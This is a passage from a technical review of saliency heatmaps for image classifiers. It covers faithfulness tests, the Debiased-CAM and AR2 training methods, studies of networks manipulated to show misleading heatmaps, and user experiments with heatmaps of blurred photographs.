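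Lighting and colour cause related problems. Replacing pixels with black changes almost nothing in the dark parts of a night photograph, so the test mainly measures the effect of hiding the lamps. If a network uses an orange cast as evidence for "Dusk", filling the removed pixels with the picture's average colour preserves the cast, and the probability of "Dusk" hardly drops. Neutral grey removes the cast, but the probability then depends on how much of the picture is grey, not on which part. Because the cast covers the whole picture, every heatmap scores about the same as a random one.

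ROAR cannot show how the original network responded to unfamiliar blur, because it retrains the network on blurred pictures with holes, and the retrained network adapts to the blur as well as to the holes.

#### Low starting confidence

Suppose blur lowers the starting probability in the worked example from 0.90 to 0.24, while the final probability stays at 0.02. The curves then drop a quarter as far as before. If their shapes do not change, the deletion area is 0.07 for the good heatmap and 0.14 for the random one. The random heatmap for the blurred picture therefore scores better than the good heatmap for the clean picture, which had 0.22. Comparing raw deletion areas across blur levels would suggest that heatmaps become more faithful as the network becomes less confident.

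*FRInGe* (2026) deals with low starting confidence by rescaling the curve, so that the original picture counts as 1 and a fully blurred one as 0. A similar correction is to compare the heatmap with a random control on the same picture:

$$\frac{\text{control's deletion area}-\text{heatmap's deletion area}}{h_0-h_n}$$

This gives 0.32 for both the clean and the blurred picture in the example. But dividing also magnifies chance fluctuations, in this case by a factor of four. If the fill-in hardly lowers the network's confidence, the denominator is close to zero and the result is meaningless.

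Another option is to use only images that the network classifies correctly. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) did this to check whether weak classifiers had distorted its comparison of four types of network. It kept the 140 of 198 images that all four classified correctly, and the ranking of the networks did not change. If the images were blurred, this method would keep the ones that the blur had harmed least, so the results would not apply to the rest.

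#### Which class, and which output

When the predicted label is wrong, the deletion curve depends heavily on which class's probability is tracked. Ahmed and Syfullah's network made 40 errors, in which it gave the wrong class an average probability of 0.81 and the true class only 0.09. A deletion curve for the true class would therefore start near zero.

The choice between probability and class score matters as well. In the earlier example of a blurred picture labelled "Dog", the man and the smear that used to be the fish accounted for both class scores. If hiding a region simply removes its contributions, the outputs change as follows:

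| Hidden region | Score for "Dog" | Score for "Fish" | Probability of "Dog" | Probability of "Fish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 4 | 73% | 27% |
| man | 2 | 0.5 | 82% | 18% |
| smear | 3 | 3.5 | 38% | 62% |

The CAM for "Dog" is brightest on the man, and hiding him lowers the score for "Dog" the most. But it raises the probability of "Dog", because the score for "Fish" falls even more. A deletion test that records probabilities would therefore reject a heatmap that is exactly right about the class score. This is more likely to matter when blur brings the scores of competing classes closer together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a rule that applies here, which is to check that methods explain the same output at the same level of detail before interpreting a disagreement between them.

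### A protocol with two separate tests

Faithfulness to the model and clean-map agreement need separate tests. The removal test uses only the biased picture and the network that labelled it:

1. Choose the class that the network predicted for the biased picture, and record the output that the heatmap explains, normally the class score. If the true class is different, test its heatmap separately.
2. Choose at least two fill-ins before looking at any results. If one is a blur, make it much wider than the blur already in the picture.
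3. Fill the whole picture and run the network. If the output for the chosen class barely falls, discard that fill-in. Picard and colleagues found that networks still made confident predictions from many completely filled images.
4. Run deletion and insertion with the heatmap and with controls of the same smoothness, such as copies of the heatmap shifted by random distances. Add a plain blob in the middle of the picture, since photographs usually have their subject there.
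5. Divide the heatmap's advantage over the controls by the difference between the first and last output. Report each fill-in separately, along with the number of pictures where this difference was too small to use.

Researchers can try out the pixel-removal test on a network built so that it cannot see part of the image, or on one with a planted spurious signal, because they already know which heatmaps are wrong.

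The agreement test correlates a heatmap with the reference network's clean heatmap for the same class. If the network being tested is not the reference network, the comparison should also include the tested network's own clean heatmap.

| Removal test on the biased picture | Clean-map agreement | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| better than the controls | high | the network relies on much the same places as the clean heatmap marks |
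| better than the controls | low | the network relies on other places, and the heatmap shows this |
| no better than the controls | high | the heatmap looks right but may not describe this prediction |
| no better than the controls | low | the heatmap is poor evidence about the network, so try another method |

The last two rows are less certain than the first two. A heatmap can fail the removal test because it is wrong, because the evidence is spread over the whole picture, or because the network has a second source of the same information. Hiding the suspected regions one at a time and then together can reveal a second source. If hiding the man or the fish alone changes little, but hiding both removes the label, the network could use either.

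## Training a network to keep its clean-image heatmap

Fine-tuning on blurred pictures trains a network only to predict the correct label, so its heatmap can still miss the fish when it correctly predicts "Fish". Zhang and colleagues address this with Debiased-CAM, which trains a second network to label a biased image correctly and to reproduce the heatmap that a reference network gave for the clean version.

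### Debiased-CAM step by step

The training has four steps:

1. Train a reference network on clean images and their labels.
2. Store its Grad-CAM heatmap for the correct class of each clean image.
3. Make a biased copy of each image, for example by blurring it.
4. Train a second network on the biased copies. For each copy, it predicts the label, the stored heatmap and the strength of the bias.

The reference network supplies the target heatmaps, so nobody has to outline the fish by hand. The second network can learn from blurred copies, labels and stored heatmaps. This makes the method suitable for private photographs, because the clean originals can stay with their owner.

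The full loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, has three parts:

$$L=L_y(y,\hat y)+\omega_M\,L_M(\tilde M,\hat M)+\omega_b\,L_b(b,\hat b)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\tilde M$ the stored clean heatmap and $b$ the true strength of the bias, and a hat marks the second network's prediction of each. The label loss $L_y$ is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, summed over the words for captions. The heatmap loss $L_M$ is the mean squared difference between the predicted and stored heatmaps, and $L_b$ is the squared error in the predicted bias strength. The weights $\omega_M$ and $\omega_b$ scale $L_M$ and $L_b$.

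Suppose the network gives "Fish" a probability of 50%, so the label loss is 0.69. If the stored heatmap is (0, 0, 1, 3) and the predicted one is (0, 1, 1, 2), the heatmap loss is 0.5. If the network estimates a blur width of 18 when the true width is 16, the bias loss is 4. Without a small weight $\omega_b$, the bias loss would dominate training.

#### Grad-CAM as an output

Grad-CAM is normally run after training. Zhang and colleagues build it into the network as three extra layers, which compute the gradients, average them, and combine the feature maps. These layers have no weights of their own. A second input specifies which class to explain.

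Every step of the calculation is differentiable, so the training algorithm can compute how each weight in the network affects the heatmap error. Take one cell in a network with a pooling ending. The earlier layers give it a value of 4, a filter multiplies this by 0.5, and the final layer multiplies the result by 1. Apart from a constant factor, the heat at this cell is 2. If the stored heatmap has 6 there, the squared error is 16. Raising the filter's weight by 0.1 lowers the error to 13.0, and raising the final layer's weight by 0.1 lowers it to 14.4. Training therefore raises both weights, which changes the heatmap.

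Training on Grad-CAM heatmaps takes extra memory, because a heatmap is already computed from a gradient and training needs the gradient of that gradient. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured time and memory use on a vision transformer. One pass through ImageNet took 2.6 hours and 33.7 gigabytes with ordinary training, and 5.4 hours and 64.2 gigabytes with CGC, an older method that also trains on gradient-based heatmaps.

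The gradient of the probability in the printed formula is again a problem because it makes the heatmap fade as the network becomes more certain. A confident reference network would store almost blank heatmaps, and the heatmap loss would have hardly any effect on the easiest images. The large gains Zhang and colleagues measured suggest that their code rescales the heatmaps or uses class scores.

#### Four variants

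Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of the second network:

| Variant | Treatment of the heatmap error | Bias in the training pictures | Predicts the bias level |
|---|---|---|---|
| single-task, single-bias | added to the label loss as a plain number | one level | no |
| single-task, multi-bias | added to the label loss as a plain number | a random level for each picture | yes |
| multi-task, single-bias | trains the network through the Grad-CAM layers | one level | no |
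| multi-task, multi-bias | trains the network through the Grad-CAM layers | a random level for each picture | yes |

The multi-task networks had the highest clean-map agreement and performed better than the single-task ones. Why the single-task networks improved at all is less clear. A heatmap error added to the loss as a constant does not change the gradient, so a single-task network should learn exactly what a fine-tuned one learns, but Zhang and colleagues report gains in both performance and agreement. Perhaps the heatmap error influenced which version of the network they kept, or perhaps part of it did affect the weights.

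A single-bias network suits a camera with a known, constant blur. When the blur varies, the multi-bias network is more practical, and on ImageNette it did only marginally worse than networks trained separately for each level. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its accurate estimates of the blur level. But every multi-bias variant that learned from heatmaps also predicted the level, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of this extra task from that of varied training pictures. The estimates were very accurate for blur and lighting but poorer for blue casts, which were harder to distinguish from neutral pictures.

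### What the gains compare

The published gains use two different comparisons:

| Study | Largest gain | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, performance | 2.33 times | the debiased network's improvement with the fine-tuned network's improvement |
| ImageNette, agreement | 6.03 times | the debiased network's improvement with the fine-tuned network's improvement |
| wearable camera, agreement | 229% | the debiased network's score with the ordinary network's score |
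| captions, agreement | 224% | the debiased network's score with the ordinary network's score |

For ImageNette, both improvements start from the ordinary network's score at the same blur level:

$$\frac{\text{debiased}-\text{ordinary}}{\text{fine-tuned}-\text{ordinary}}$$

If the ordinary network had an agreement of 0.60, the fine-tuned one 0.65 and the debiased one 0.90, this ratio would be 6, even though the debiased network's agreement would be only 38% higher than the fine-tuned network's. The ratio also becomes very large when fine-tuning hardly helps.

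On the wearable-camera pictures, the debiased network's agreement was 229% higher than the ordinary network's, or 3.29 times as high. Fine-tuning raised agreement by at most 44%, so the debiased network's agreement was at least 2.3 times the fine-tuned network's. Dividing the debiased network's improvement by the fine-tuned network's, as was done for ImageNette, would give a ratio of at least 5.2.

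The captioning gain is the least impressive because agreement was low for every network. A gain of 224% would raise a baseline score of 0.10 to only 0.32. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training signal weakened as it passed back through the many steps of the sentence generator.

Debiased training also helped with the other systematic errors. With colour casts, it raised both agreement and performance, whereas fine-tuning had lowered agreement. The multi-bias network labelled pictures without a cast better than the ordinary network did. In the day-to-night study, its heatmaps changed the least. The blur results also held for VGG16, ResNet50 and Xception.

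Matching the heatmaps did not reduce performance, possibly because attention to the right places helps the network recognise the fish. But a stored heatmap also gives the second network a lot of information about the sharp picture that a label does not, which could help even if attention played no role.

### AR2

Zhang, Wang and Zhao use the same idea mainly to make labels more accurate. Their method, AR2, starts with a trained network and makes two copies. One copy stays unchanged as the reference, and the other learns to produce the reference's clean heatmaps. The heatmaps are CAMs:

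$$L_{\text{CAM}}=\sum_{c}\Big[\text{MSE}\big(M^c(x),\,M^c_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)+\alpha\,\text{MSE}\big(M^c(x_b),\,M^c_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between two maps, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The loss pulls the heatmaps for the biased and clean images towards the same fixed target. Without a fixed target, a network could make its two heatmaps match by making both blank. Zhang, Wang and Zhao found that matching the two directly gave less robust networks.

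AR2 sums over the top few classes for the clean image and for the distorted one, whereas Debiased-CAM uses only the correct class. If blur changes the prediction from "Fish" to "Dog", AR2 also corrects the map for "Dog". The reference map for "Dog" on the clean image should contain little evidence, so matching it lowers the score for "Dog".

AR2 alternates between two training phases and never combines their losses. The first phase changes the convolutional layers to reduce the heatmap loss while the final layers stay fixed. The second fine-tunes the network on the labels of clean and distorted pictures. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, AR2 went through 30 rounds, with one step of each phase per round. For ImageNet, it went through 10 rounds, each with two heatmap steps and one label step.

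#### Results on distorted pictures

The tests used standard sets of distorted pictures, with 15 kinds of distortion, each at five levels of severity. The mean corruption error compares a network's errors on these pictures with a baseline network's errors, and lower is better. Because the score is relative to the baseline, it can exceed 100, and a score of 30.4 does not mean that 30.4% of the labels were wrong.

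| Network | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 94.2 | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| AR2 without the heatmap phase | 82.0 | 69.2 | not reported |
| best competing method | 40.5 | 61.3 | 64.1 |
| AR2 | 30.4 | 48.7 | 54.0 |

The best competitor was DeepRepair on both CIFAR datasets and AugMix on ImageNet. The comparison gives AR2 an advantage because each of its averages combines results from 15 networks, each trained on one kind of distortion at the middle level of severity and scored on that same kind. AugMix uses a single network trained on generic alterations. To get AR2's results in practice, a user would have to know which distortion a picture has and pick the matching network. Zhang, Wang and Zhao describe the need for separate networks as a limitation and plan a unified version.

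Repairing a network's weakness to one distortion usually did not make it worse on others. On CIFAR-10-C, performance fell in 7 of the 210 combinations of a repaired network and a different distortion. On ImageNet-C, it fell in 72 of 210, by an average of 0.84 points. The repaired networks misclassified 6.1% to 7.5% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 8.6% for the ordinary network. On clean ImageNet pictures, their error rates were 23.8% to 24.5%, compared with 23.9% for the ordinary network.

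AR2's results on the blurred images in ImageNet-C depended on the type of blur. It clearly beat AugMix on motion blur (52.6 against 58.9) and zoom blur (44.4 against 63.5). On defocus blur, the type closest to the Gaussian blur in the Debiased-CAM studies, AR2 scored 71.5, which was worse than AugMix's 63.4 and only slightly better than the ordinary network's 74.9.

#### What the heatmap phase contributes

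Removing the heatmap phase raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 30.4 to 82.0. This is weaker evidence for aligning attention than the gap suggests, because the version without the phase was surprisingly weak. It scored 166.0 under Gaussian noise, even though it had trained on that noise, while AugMix scored 68.5. Dropping the phase may also have reduced the network's total training.

The heatmap loss also transfers more than locations. With a pooling ending and a fixed final layer, the mean of each CAM is the class score, apart from a constant that both networks share. The difference between the two scores therefore cannot exceed a limit set by the heatmap loss:

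$$\big(s_c(x_b)-s^{\text{ref}}_c(x)\big)^2=\Big(\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\big(M^c_{ij}(x_b)-M^c_{\text{ref},ij}(x)\big)\Big)^2\le\text{MSE}\big(M^c(x_b),M^c_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

If the mean squared difference between the heatmaps is 0.01, the class score for the blurred picture is within 0.1 of the reference network's score for the sharp one. The heatmap phase therefore also trains the network to match the reference network's class scores, without using labels. Zhang, Wang and Zhao did not test a version that matched only the class scores, which would show how much matching the locations adds.

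### What a matching heatmap proves

Both methods mainly used networks with pooling at the end. In such a network, changing the CAM also changes how the network computes the class score. If the CAM for "Fish" moves from the man to the fish, the final layer gets more of the score from the cells over the fish.

However, those cells can respond to pixels elsewhere. Suppose a row of four cells covers the picture, with the fish in the second and the man in the third. An early filter responds to the man and outputs (0, 0, 4, 0). A later 3 by 3 filter has a single non-zero weight, a 1 for the neighbour on the right, so it shifts every value one cell to the left and outputs (0, 4, 0, 0). With a final-layer weight of 1, this is also the CAM for "Fish". It matches a clean heatmap that peaks on the fish, and every cell's contribution is correct. Yet hiding the man would reduce the score to zero, and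 hiding the fish would not change it.

A network could learn this shortcut if the man's position usually predicted where the fish was. The shortcut would lower the heatmap loss as much as finding the fish itself would. The risk is greatest under heavy blur, when few details of the fish are left.

The constant $b_c$ leaves a second gap. If one feature map contains the same blob in the middle for every picture, the blob adds the same amount to every score for "Fish", and the constant can subtract that amount. The blob then has no effect on any prediction, but it raises the agreement whenever the clean heatmap peaks in the middle, as it often does in photographs of a single object. AR2 closes this gap during its heatmap phase, when the final layer cannot change. For Debiased-CAM, correlating each clean heatmap with the average clean heatmap would show how much agreement a fixed blob can achieve.

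### Networks trained to show misleading heatmaps

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three ImageNet networks to produce misleading heatmaps, using a loss of the same form as Debiased-CAM's. One part of the loss rewarded correct labels and the other rewarded a heatmap of the researchers' choice. In one version, the heatmap had to mark the frame of the picture, whatever the picture showed. In another, it had to avoid the places the original heatmap had marked most strongly.

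| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy, frame marked | Heatmaps altered | Accuracy, top places avoided | Heatmaps altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% | 72.1% | 96.0% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% | 74.7% | 99.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 98.3% |

A heatmap counts as altered if Grad-CAM changed by more than a set threshold, and the share of altered heatmaps is calculated over 10,000 test pictures. The manipulation would be hard to notice from accuracy alone.

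Heo and colleagues then tested whether the altered DenseNet, whose heatmaps avoided the places the original heatmaps ranked highest, had started to use different pixels. They removed parts of the pictures in the order given by the original heatmaps, in the order given by the altered heatmaps, or at random. Removing the places marked by the original heatmaps harmed the original and altered networks almost equally. Removing the places marked by the altered heatmaps did less harm than removing random ones. The altered network therefore still relied on much the same pixels as before, although its heatmaps highlighted others.

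A DenseNet ends in pooling, so this looks like the shortcut in the four-cell example. Another possible cause is that the researchers took the heatmaps from before the normalisation and ReLU that precede the pooling. Heatmaps taken there do not have to match the contributions to the score.

In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) achieved the same effect without training. They added one feature map with very large values to a VGG-16, gave it large weights in the next layer, and adjusted that layer's constants to cancel the map's effect. The extra map overwhelmed the others in Grad-CAM's weighted sum, so the heatmap showed a smiley face for every picture. Accuracy stayed at 71.59%. In another version, the heatmap was normal until a particular sticker appeared in the picture. They add that ordinary training might produce a network with misleading Grad-CAM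 heatmaps by accident.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) also warns against treating common explanation methods as proof that an algorithm decides fairly and sensibly. It proposes keeping only the part of an explanation that lies along directions in which real data vary, but finding those directions takes a lot of computation for large photographs. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) shows that heatmaps from models that combine images and language can also be steered to chosen targets without changing the predictions.

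These results do not show that Debiased-CAM's heatmaps are misleading. Heo and colleagues chose targets that conflicted with the evidence, and their networks lost some accuracy. A clean heatmap usually marks the object, and a natural way for a network to match it is to use what remains of the fish. Debiased-CAM and AR2 also improved accuracy on biased pictures, which changing only the heatmap would not do. But Debiased-CAM trains the network to match the clean heatmap, so a close match is not independent evidence that the network uses the fish.

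### Tests that do not rely on the trained heatmap

A removal test on the retrained network could provide such evidence, but neither the Debiased-CAM paper nor the AR2 paper reports one. Both instead report accuracy and example heatmaps, and the Debiased-CAM paper also reports agreement scores and user ratings. Studies of related training methods give some idea of what a more direct test might find.

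In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) trained student networks to match a teacher network's probabilities, either alone or together with its heatmaps. In the training pictures, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. The teacher had learned to use the birds, not the background. The test pictures had the backgrounds swapped, so a student that relied on the background would be wrong.

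| Student network | Accuracy, probabilities only | Accuracy, probabilities and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5% | 32.2% |
| EfficientNet | 27.5% | 37.8% |
| MobileNet | 22.3% | 36.0% |
| ShuffleNet | 23.1% | 37.0% |

Matching Grad-CAM heatmaps changed what the students used. The teacher's probabilities can't explain the change, since both groups of students learned from them. But all the students scored well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two classes, so the background still misled them more often than not.

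Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, compared several heatmap methods on the same retrained network. Their training pictures were handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner, and the shade of the square revealed the digit. In the test pictures, the shade was random. An ordinary network's accuracy fell to 78.9%. The researchers then penalised the network whenever Grad-CAM marked the square:

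| Method used for the heatmap | Share of the square marked, ordinary training | Share of the square marked, Grad-CAM penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| input gradients | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 41.3% | 21.0% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 33.3% |

Test accuracy rose to 97.4%, close to the 98.8% of a network trained without squares, so the network had largely stopped relying on the square. Grad-CAM improved the most by far, as expected, because it was the method used in training. The other methods still marked the square to some extent, either because the network still used it a little or because these methods marked it wrongly.

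Rewarding heat on the digit worked less reliably than penalising heat on the square. With a reward based on Grad-CAM, accuracy rose to 96.6%, but Grad-CAM marked more of the square than before (46.8%). In a harder version with pictures of clothing, accuracy was 58.2% with the reward, 58.3% with ordinary training and 89.1% without squares. Debiased-CAM's squared error rewards heat in the right places and penalises it elsewhere, so it should behave more like a mixture of the two methods. It would still be useful to check it with a second heatmap method that was not used in training.

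### Errors inherited from the reference network

Even if the second network uses the pixels its heatmap marks, those may be the wrong pixels. If the reference network recognises a tench by the angler's fingers, the heatmap loss trains the second network to look for the fingers in the blurred picture. The loss also penalises the second network for switching from a misleading background to the fish.

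Grad-CAM can add errors of its own. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the wearable-camera study with VGG16, which flattens its feature maps, the averaged gradients may have marked cells that did not contribute to the class score. The second network would then have learned to reproduce these errors. AR2's CAMs on ResNets avoid this problem, but the reference network could still use the wrong evidence.

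Parchami-Araghi and colleagues demonstrated how closely students copy a teacher's heatmaps. One teacher concentrated its heat inside the objects but covered little of them, while another covered more of each object. The table shows how well the heatmaps covered boxes drawn around the objects, measured by intersection over union:

| Network | Narrow teacher | Broad teacher |
|---|---|---|
| teacher | 21.3% | 49.7% |
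| student, probabilities only | 31.6% | 35.7% |
| student, probabilities and heatmaps | 24.8% | 45.7% |

Learning from the narrow teacher's heatmaps reduced the student's coverage to below the 29.0% of a student without a teacher, but it also made the student more accurate. Higher accuracy therefore does not mean that every feature of the copied heatmap is desirable.

Stored heatmaps can also stop matching the training images when those images are changed. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cropped and flipped stored heatmaps together with their images, and the heatmaps still helped, though less than freshly computed ones. Blur and colour casts don't move anything in the image, so a stored heatmap lines up exactly with the biased copy.

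### Successors

Some recent methods also pair clean and degraded pictures but match the network's internal features instead of its heatmaps. *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) uses a single network for both versions and penalises differences in their features and predicted probabilities, with the clean version's probabilities as a fixed target. *Explainable Deepfake Detection with Feature-robust Augmentation and Evidence-grounded Explanation Optimization* (2026) uses a teacher network that receives only clean pictures and a student network that learns to produce the same features from degraded ones. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the target improves during training.

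Matching features can be a stricter requirement than matching heatmaps. If two networks have the same final layer and the same value in every cell of every feature map, their CAMs are identical, but different feature values can also produce identical CAMs. For example, with final-layer weights of 2 and −1, the feature values 4 and 0 give a heat of 8, and so do 5 and 2. However, matching features only after pooling does not guarantee matching heatmaps, because the class scores agree but the evidence may be in different places.

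In medical imaging, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) adds an explanation loss to a network that detects fluid around the lungs. The network's accuracy was comparable to that of a network trained in the ordinary way. The networks that Heo and colleagues altered also kept most of their accuracy, so this result does not show that the explanations are faithful.

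Jiao and colleagues argue that two Grad-CAM heatmaps can match even when the network used different evidence, so they train on the results of removal tests instead. Their method divides a picture into 16 regions and searches for those that matter most. At each step, it adds the region that best supports the prediction on its own and whose removal weakens the prediction most. The search stops when the chosen regions alone give the predicted class a probability of 70%. They then train the network to make the search select the corresponding regions, in the same order, when the picture is flipped or rotated.

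They also discard unreliable targets to guard against inherited errors. A picture's regions serve as a target only if they cover a small enough area and the network labels the original picture correctly and confidently. This would exclude vague or uncertain explanations, but not the explanation of a confident prediction based on the angler's fingers.

On 100 ImageNet classes, they compared their method with CGC, which matches gradient-based heatmaps. The network was a vision transformer:

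| Training | Accuracy | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.6% | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| CGC | 92.6% | 0.410 | 0.313 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 93.3% | 0.684 | 0.052 |

Training for matching heatmaps worsened both removal scores on this network. On a larger transformer, CGC again lowered the insertion score but slightly improved the deletion score. The new method's gains partly follow from its design, because it searches for regions that do well in such tests. Accuracy is a more independent measure, and the effect on it was small. A ResNet-50 trained this way was on average 0.55 percentage points more accurate on cropped, rotated, sheared and rescaled images, and 0.12 points less accurate on clean ones.

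## How people judge and use heatmaps of blurred images

A removal test can check a heatmap against the network, but it can't show what a person will make of the heatmap. Zhang and colleagues studied this with two online experiments about an imaginary smart camera that blurs its pictures for privacy, labels them and displays a heatmap with each label. They used ten ImageNette photographs, one per class, with no blur, weak blur (a width of 16 pixels) or strong blur (32 pixels). Each photograph had three kinds of heatmap:

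- The clean map is the ordinary network's heatmap for the sharp photograph, whatever the blur in the picture on display.
- The uncorrected map is the same network's heatmap for the blurred photograph.
- The corrected map comes from a network that Debiased-CAM retrained on mixed blur levels.

### Marking the important places

In the first experiment, 32 people recruited through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk judged heatmaps for all ten photographs. For each photograph, they first saw the sharp version and its label, and ticked the most important places on a five-by-five grid. On the next page they saw the photograph at a random blur level, with all three heatmaps side by side in random order. They rated how well each heatmap represented the label, from 1 to 10 stars, and explained their ratings.

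People ticked cells before seeing a heatmap because they might otherwise have copied it. To compare the ticks with each heatmap, the researchers averaged the heat within each of the 25 cells and correlated these averages with the ticks. Suppose someone ticks five cells and a heatmap has equal heat in five cells and none elsewhere. If three cells are in both sets, the correlation is 0.5, and if none are, it is −0.25.

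| Heatmap of a blurred picture | Similarity to the ticks, as a share of the clean map's | Mean rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| clean | 100% | 7.83 |
| corrected | 69.4–79.0% | 6.00–7.21 |
| uncorrected | 21.3–43.7% | 3.05–4.98 |

The percentages are relative to the clean map's correlation with the ticks, which was also imperfect. If that correlation were 0.60, the corrected maps would be at 0.42 to 0.47 and the uncorrected ones at 0.13 to 0.26.

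Participants said they judged the maps by whether the heat covered the labelled object and its distinctive parts, stayed off other things, and had the right size and shape. One participant preferred the maps that marked all the crosses on a church roof. Another rated the clean map of a golf ball below the corrected one because the clean map's patch was slightly oblong, though interpolation largely determines a patch's shape.

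All these reasons concern how well the heatmap fits the picture. Participants had no information about which pixels the network used, so the ratings that the paper calls "truthfulness" measure plausibility. The ticks also record where people expect the evidence in a sharp photograph, not a blurred one.

### Naming the object in a blurred picture

The second experiment reversed the order, because people who had seen the sharp photograph would already know the answer. Each of the 155 participants judged seven of the ten photographs, so they could not work out the last labels by elimination. In each of the 1,085 trials, a participant saw a photograph at one blur level with the camera's label, one heatmap, and a warning that both the label and the heatmap could be wrong.

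They then divided 100 percentage points among the ten possible labels and "Others", a method called "balls and bins". Suppose the picture shows a fish and someone gives 60 points to "Dog", 30 to "Fish" and 10 to "Chain Saw". Their answer counts as "Dog", which is wrong, but their confidence in the correct label is 30%. A multiple-choice question would not record this partial knowledge or distinguish a lucky guess from a confident answer.

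Participants next rated how representative and how helpful the heatmap was. They rated it again after seeing the sharp photograph, so the researchers could separate first impressions from hindsight. The average rating of the clean maps rose from 7.7 to 8.3 the second time. The table shows the first ratings.

| Blur | Measure | Uncorrected map | Corrected map |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak | wrong labels | 18.2% | 9.5% |
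| weak | confidence in the correct label | 75.4% | 82.8% |
| weak | representative (1 to 10) | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| weak | helpful (−3 to 3) | 0.15 | 1.56 |
| strong | representative (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| strong | helpful (−3 to 3) | −0.49 | 0.60 |

Without blur, people chose the correct label 99.0% of the time, whichever heatmap they saw. Under strong blur, they were right 79.9% of the time. Corrected heatmaps did not improve these decisions, although people still rated those heatmaps as more helpful.

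The drop in labelling errors under weak blur is less certain than the difference in ratings. Each of the nine combinations of blur and heatmap had about 120 trials, so the error rates correspond to roughly 22 and 11 wrong labels, a difference of about 1.9 standard errors. Zhang and colleagues ran many tests, so they counted only results with p < 0.001 as significant. The overall effect of heatmap type on correct labelling had p = 0.043, and its interaction with blur was not significant. For the ratings, both effects had p < 0.0001.

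The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it is unclear whether the corrected maps helped people or the uncorrected maps misled them.

### Hints, blind trust and confirmation bias

Under weak blur, a good heatmap worked as a hint about where to look. One participant recognised a church only after the heatmap drew attention to the steeple. Another noticed that the heat was at "the exact spot where someone would hold a french horn". Both participants used the heatmap to find the object and then identified it themselves. This would work even if the network had not relied on that region.

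When images were strongly blurred, people often could not make out what the heatmap highlighted, so they could not check the label. One participant, who felt they were "flying a bit blind", accepted the label "French Horn" because they had no better idea.

Others judged the heatmap by what they already believed the picture showed. This confirmation bias can make people accept a bad heatmap or reject a good one. One participant thought an uncorrected map made a picture of a garbage truck clearer, but the sharp photograph showed that the heat was in the wrong place. Another thought a clean map had marked the wrong thing until they saw that the object was a dog.

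The experiment could not measure how often blind trust leads to mistakes, because the heatmaps always explained the correct label and the camera's label also appears to have been correct throughout. If so, someone who accepted every label without looking would have scored 100%. This may be why people did so well under strong blur, even though the researchers chose photographs that about half of the pilot participants could not recognise at that level.

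### How the choice of photographs affects the results

Zhang and colleagues chose photographs whose clean maps represented the label well and whose uncorrected maps, under strong blur, visibly marked irrelevant places. The corrected maps had to fall roughly between the two, so these criteria partly determined the order of the ratings. Choosing photographs this way is reasonable for testing whether people notice a difference, but it cannot show how often blur produces a misleading heatmap. The selected uncorrected maps also agreed slightly less with the clean maps than was typical in the ImageNette simulation.

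The researchers left out the wearable-camera pictures, which were often hard to recognise or did not represent their labels. A picture labelled "Watching TV", for example, could show only the ceiling. The results therefore come from well-composed photographs, even though the wearable camera was the more realistic application.

Both networks had to label the sharp photographs correctly but were allowed to mislabel the blurred versions. Zhang and colleagues show that the ordinary network predicts "Dog" when the photograph of the man and the fish is strongly blurred. Under the experiment's rules, participants would still have seen a heatmap for "Fish", whereas a real camera would display "Dog" with a heatmap for "Dog".

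### A wrong label with a convincing heatmap

Suppose the fish is now a grey smear in the man's arms, and the network chooses between two classes. The picture has three regions of equal size, which contribute to the class scores as follows:

| Class | Smear | Man | Background | Class score (mean) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 9 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 73% |
| "Fish" | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 27% |

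The camera wrongly displays "Dog" with a heatmap that is brightest on the smear. The result looks plausible because a man could well be holding a small dog, and the heatmap covers the main object and leaves out the background. The heatmap is also faithful to the model, because the network did rely on the smear. But the heatmap for "Fish" would be brightest in the same place, and even the difference between the two maps marks only the smear. The maps show the region the network used, but they can't reveal that it misidentified the object there.

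How much a convincing heatmap should increase someone's trust in a label depends on how often wrong labels come with one. Suppose 80 of 100 labels are right, and the heatmap convincingly highlights the main object for 72 of the right labels and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Of the 88 labels with a convincing heatmap, 72 are right, or 82%, so a convincing heatmap should raise trust by only about two percentage points.

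In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured something similar on real X-rays. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, on images from one American hospital and tested it there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding the network predicted, they calculated how strongly the Grad-CAM heatmap concentrated on the chest area, as a simple measure of plausibility. They compared this with the network's margin, the distance between its score and the decision threshold.

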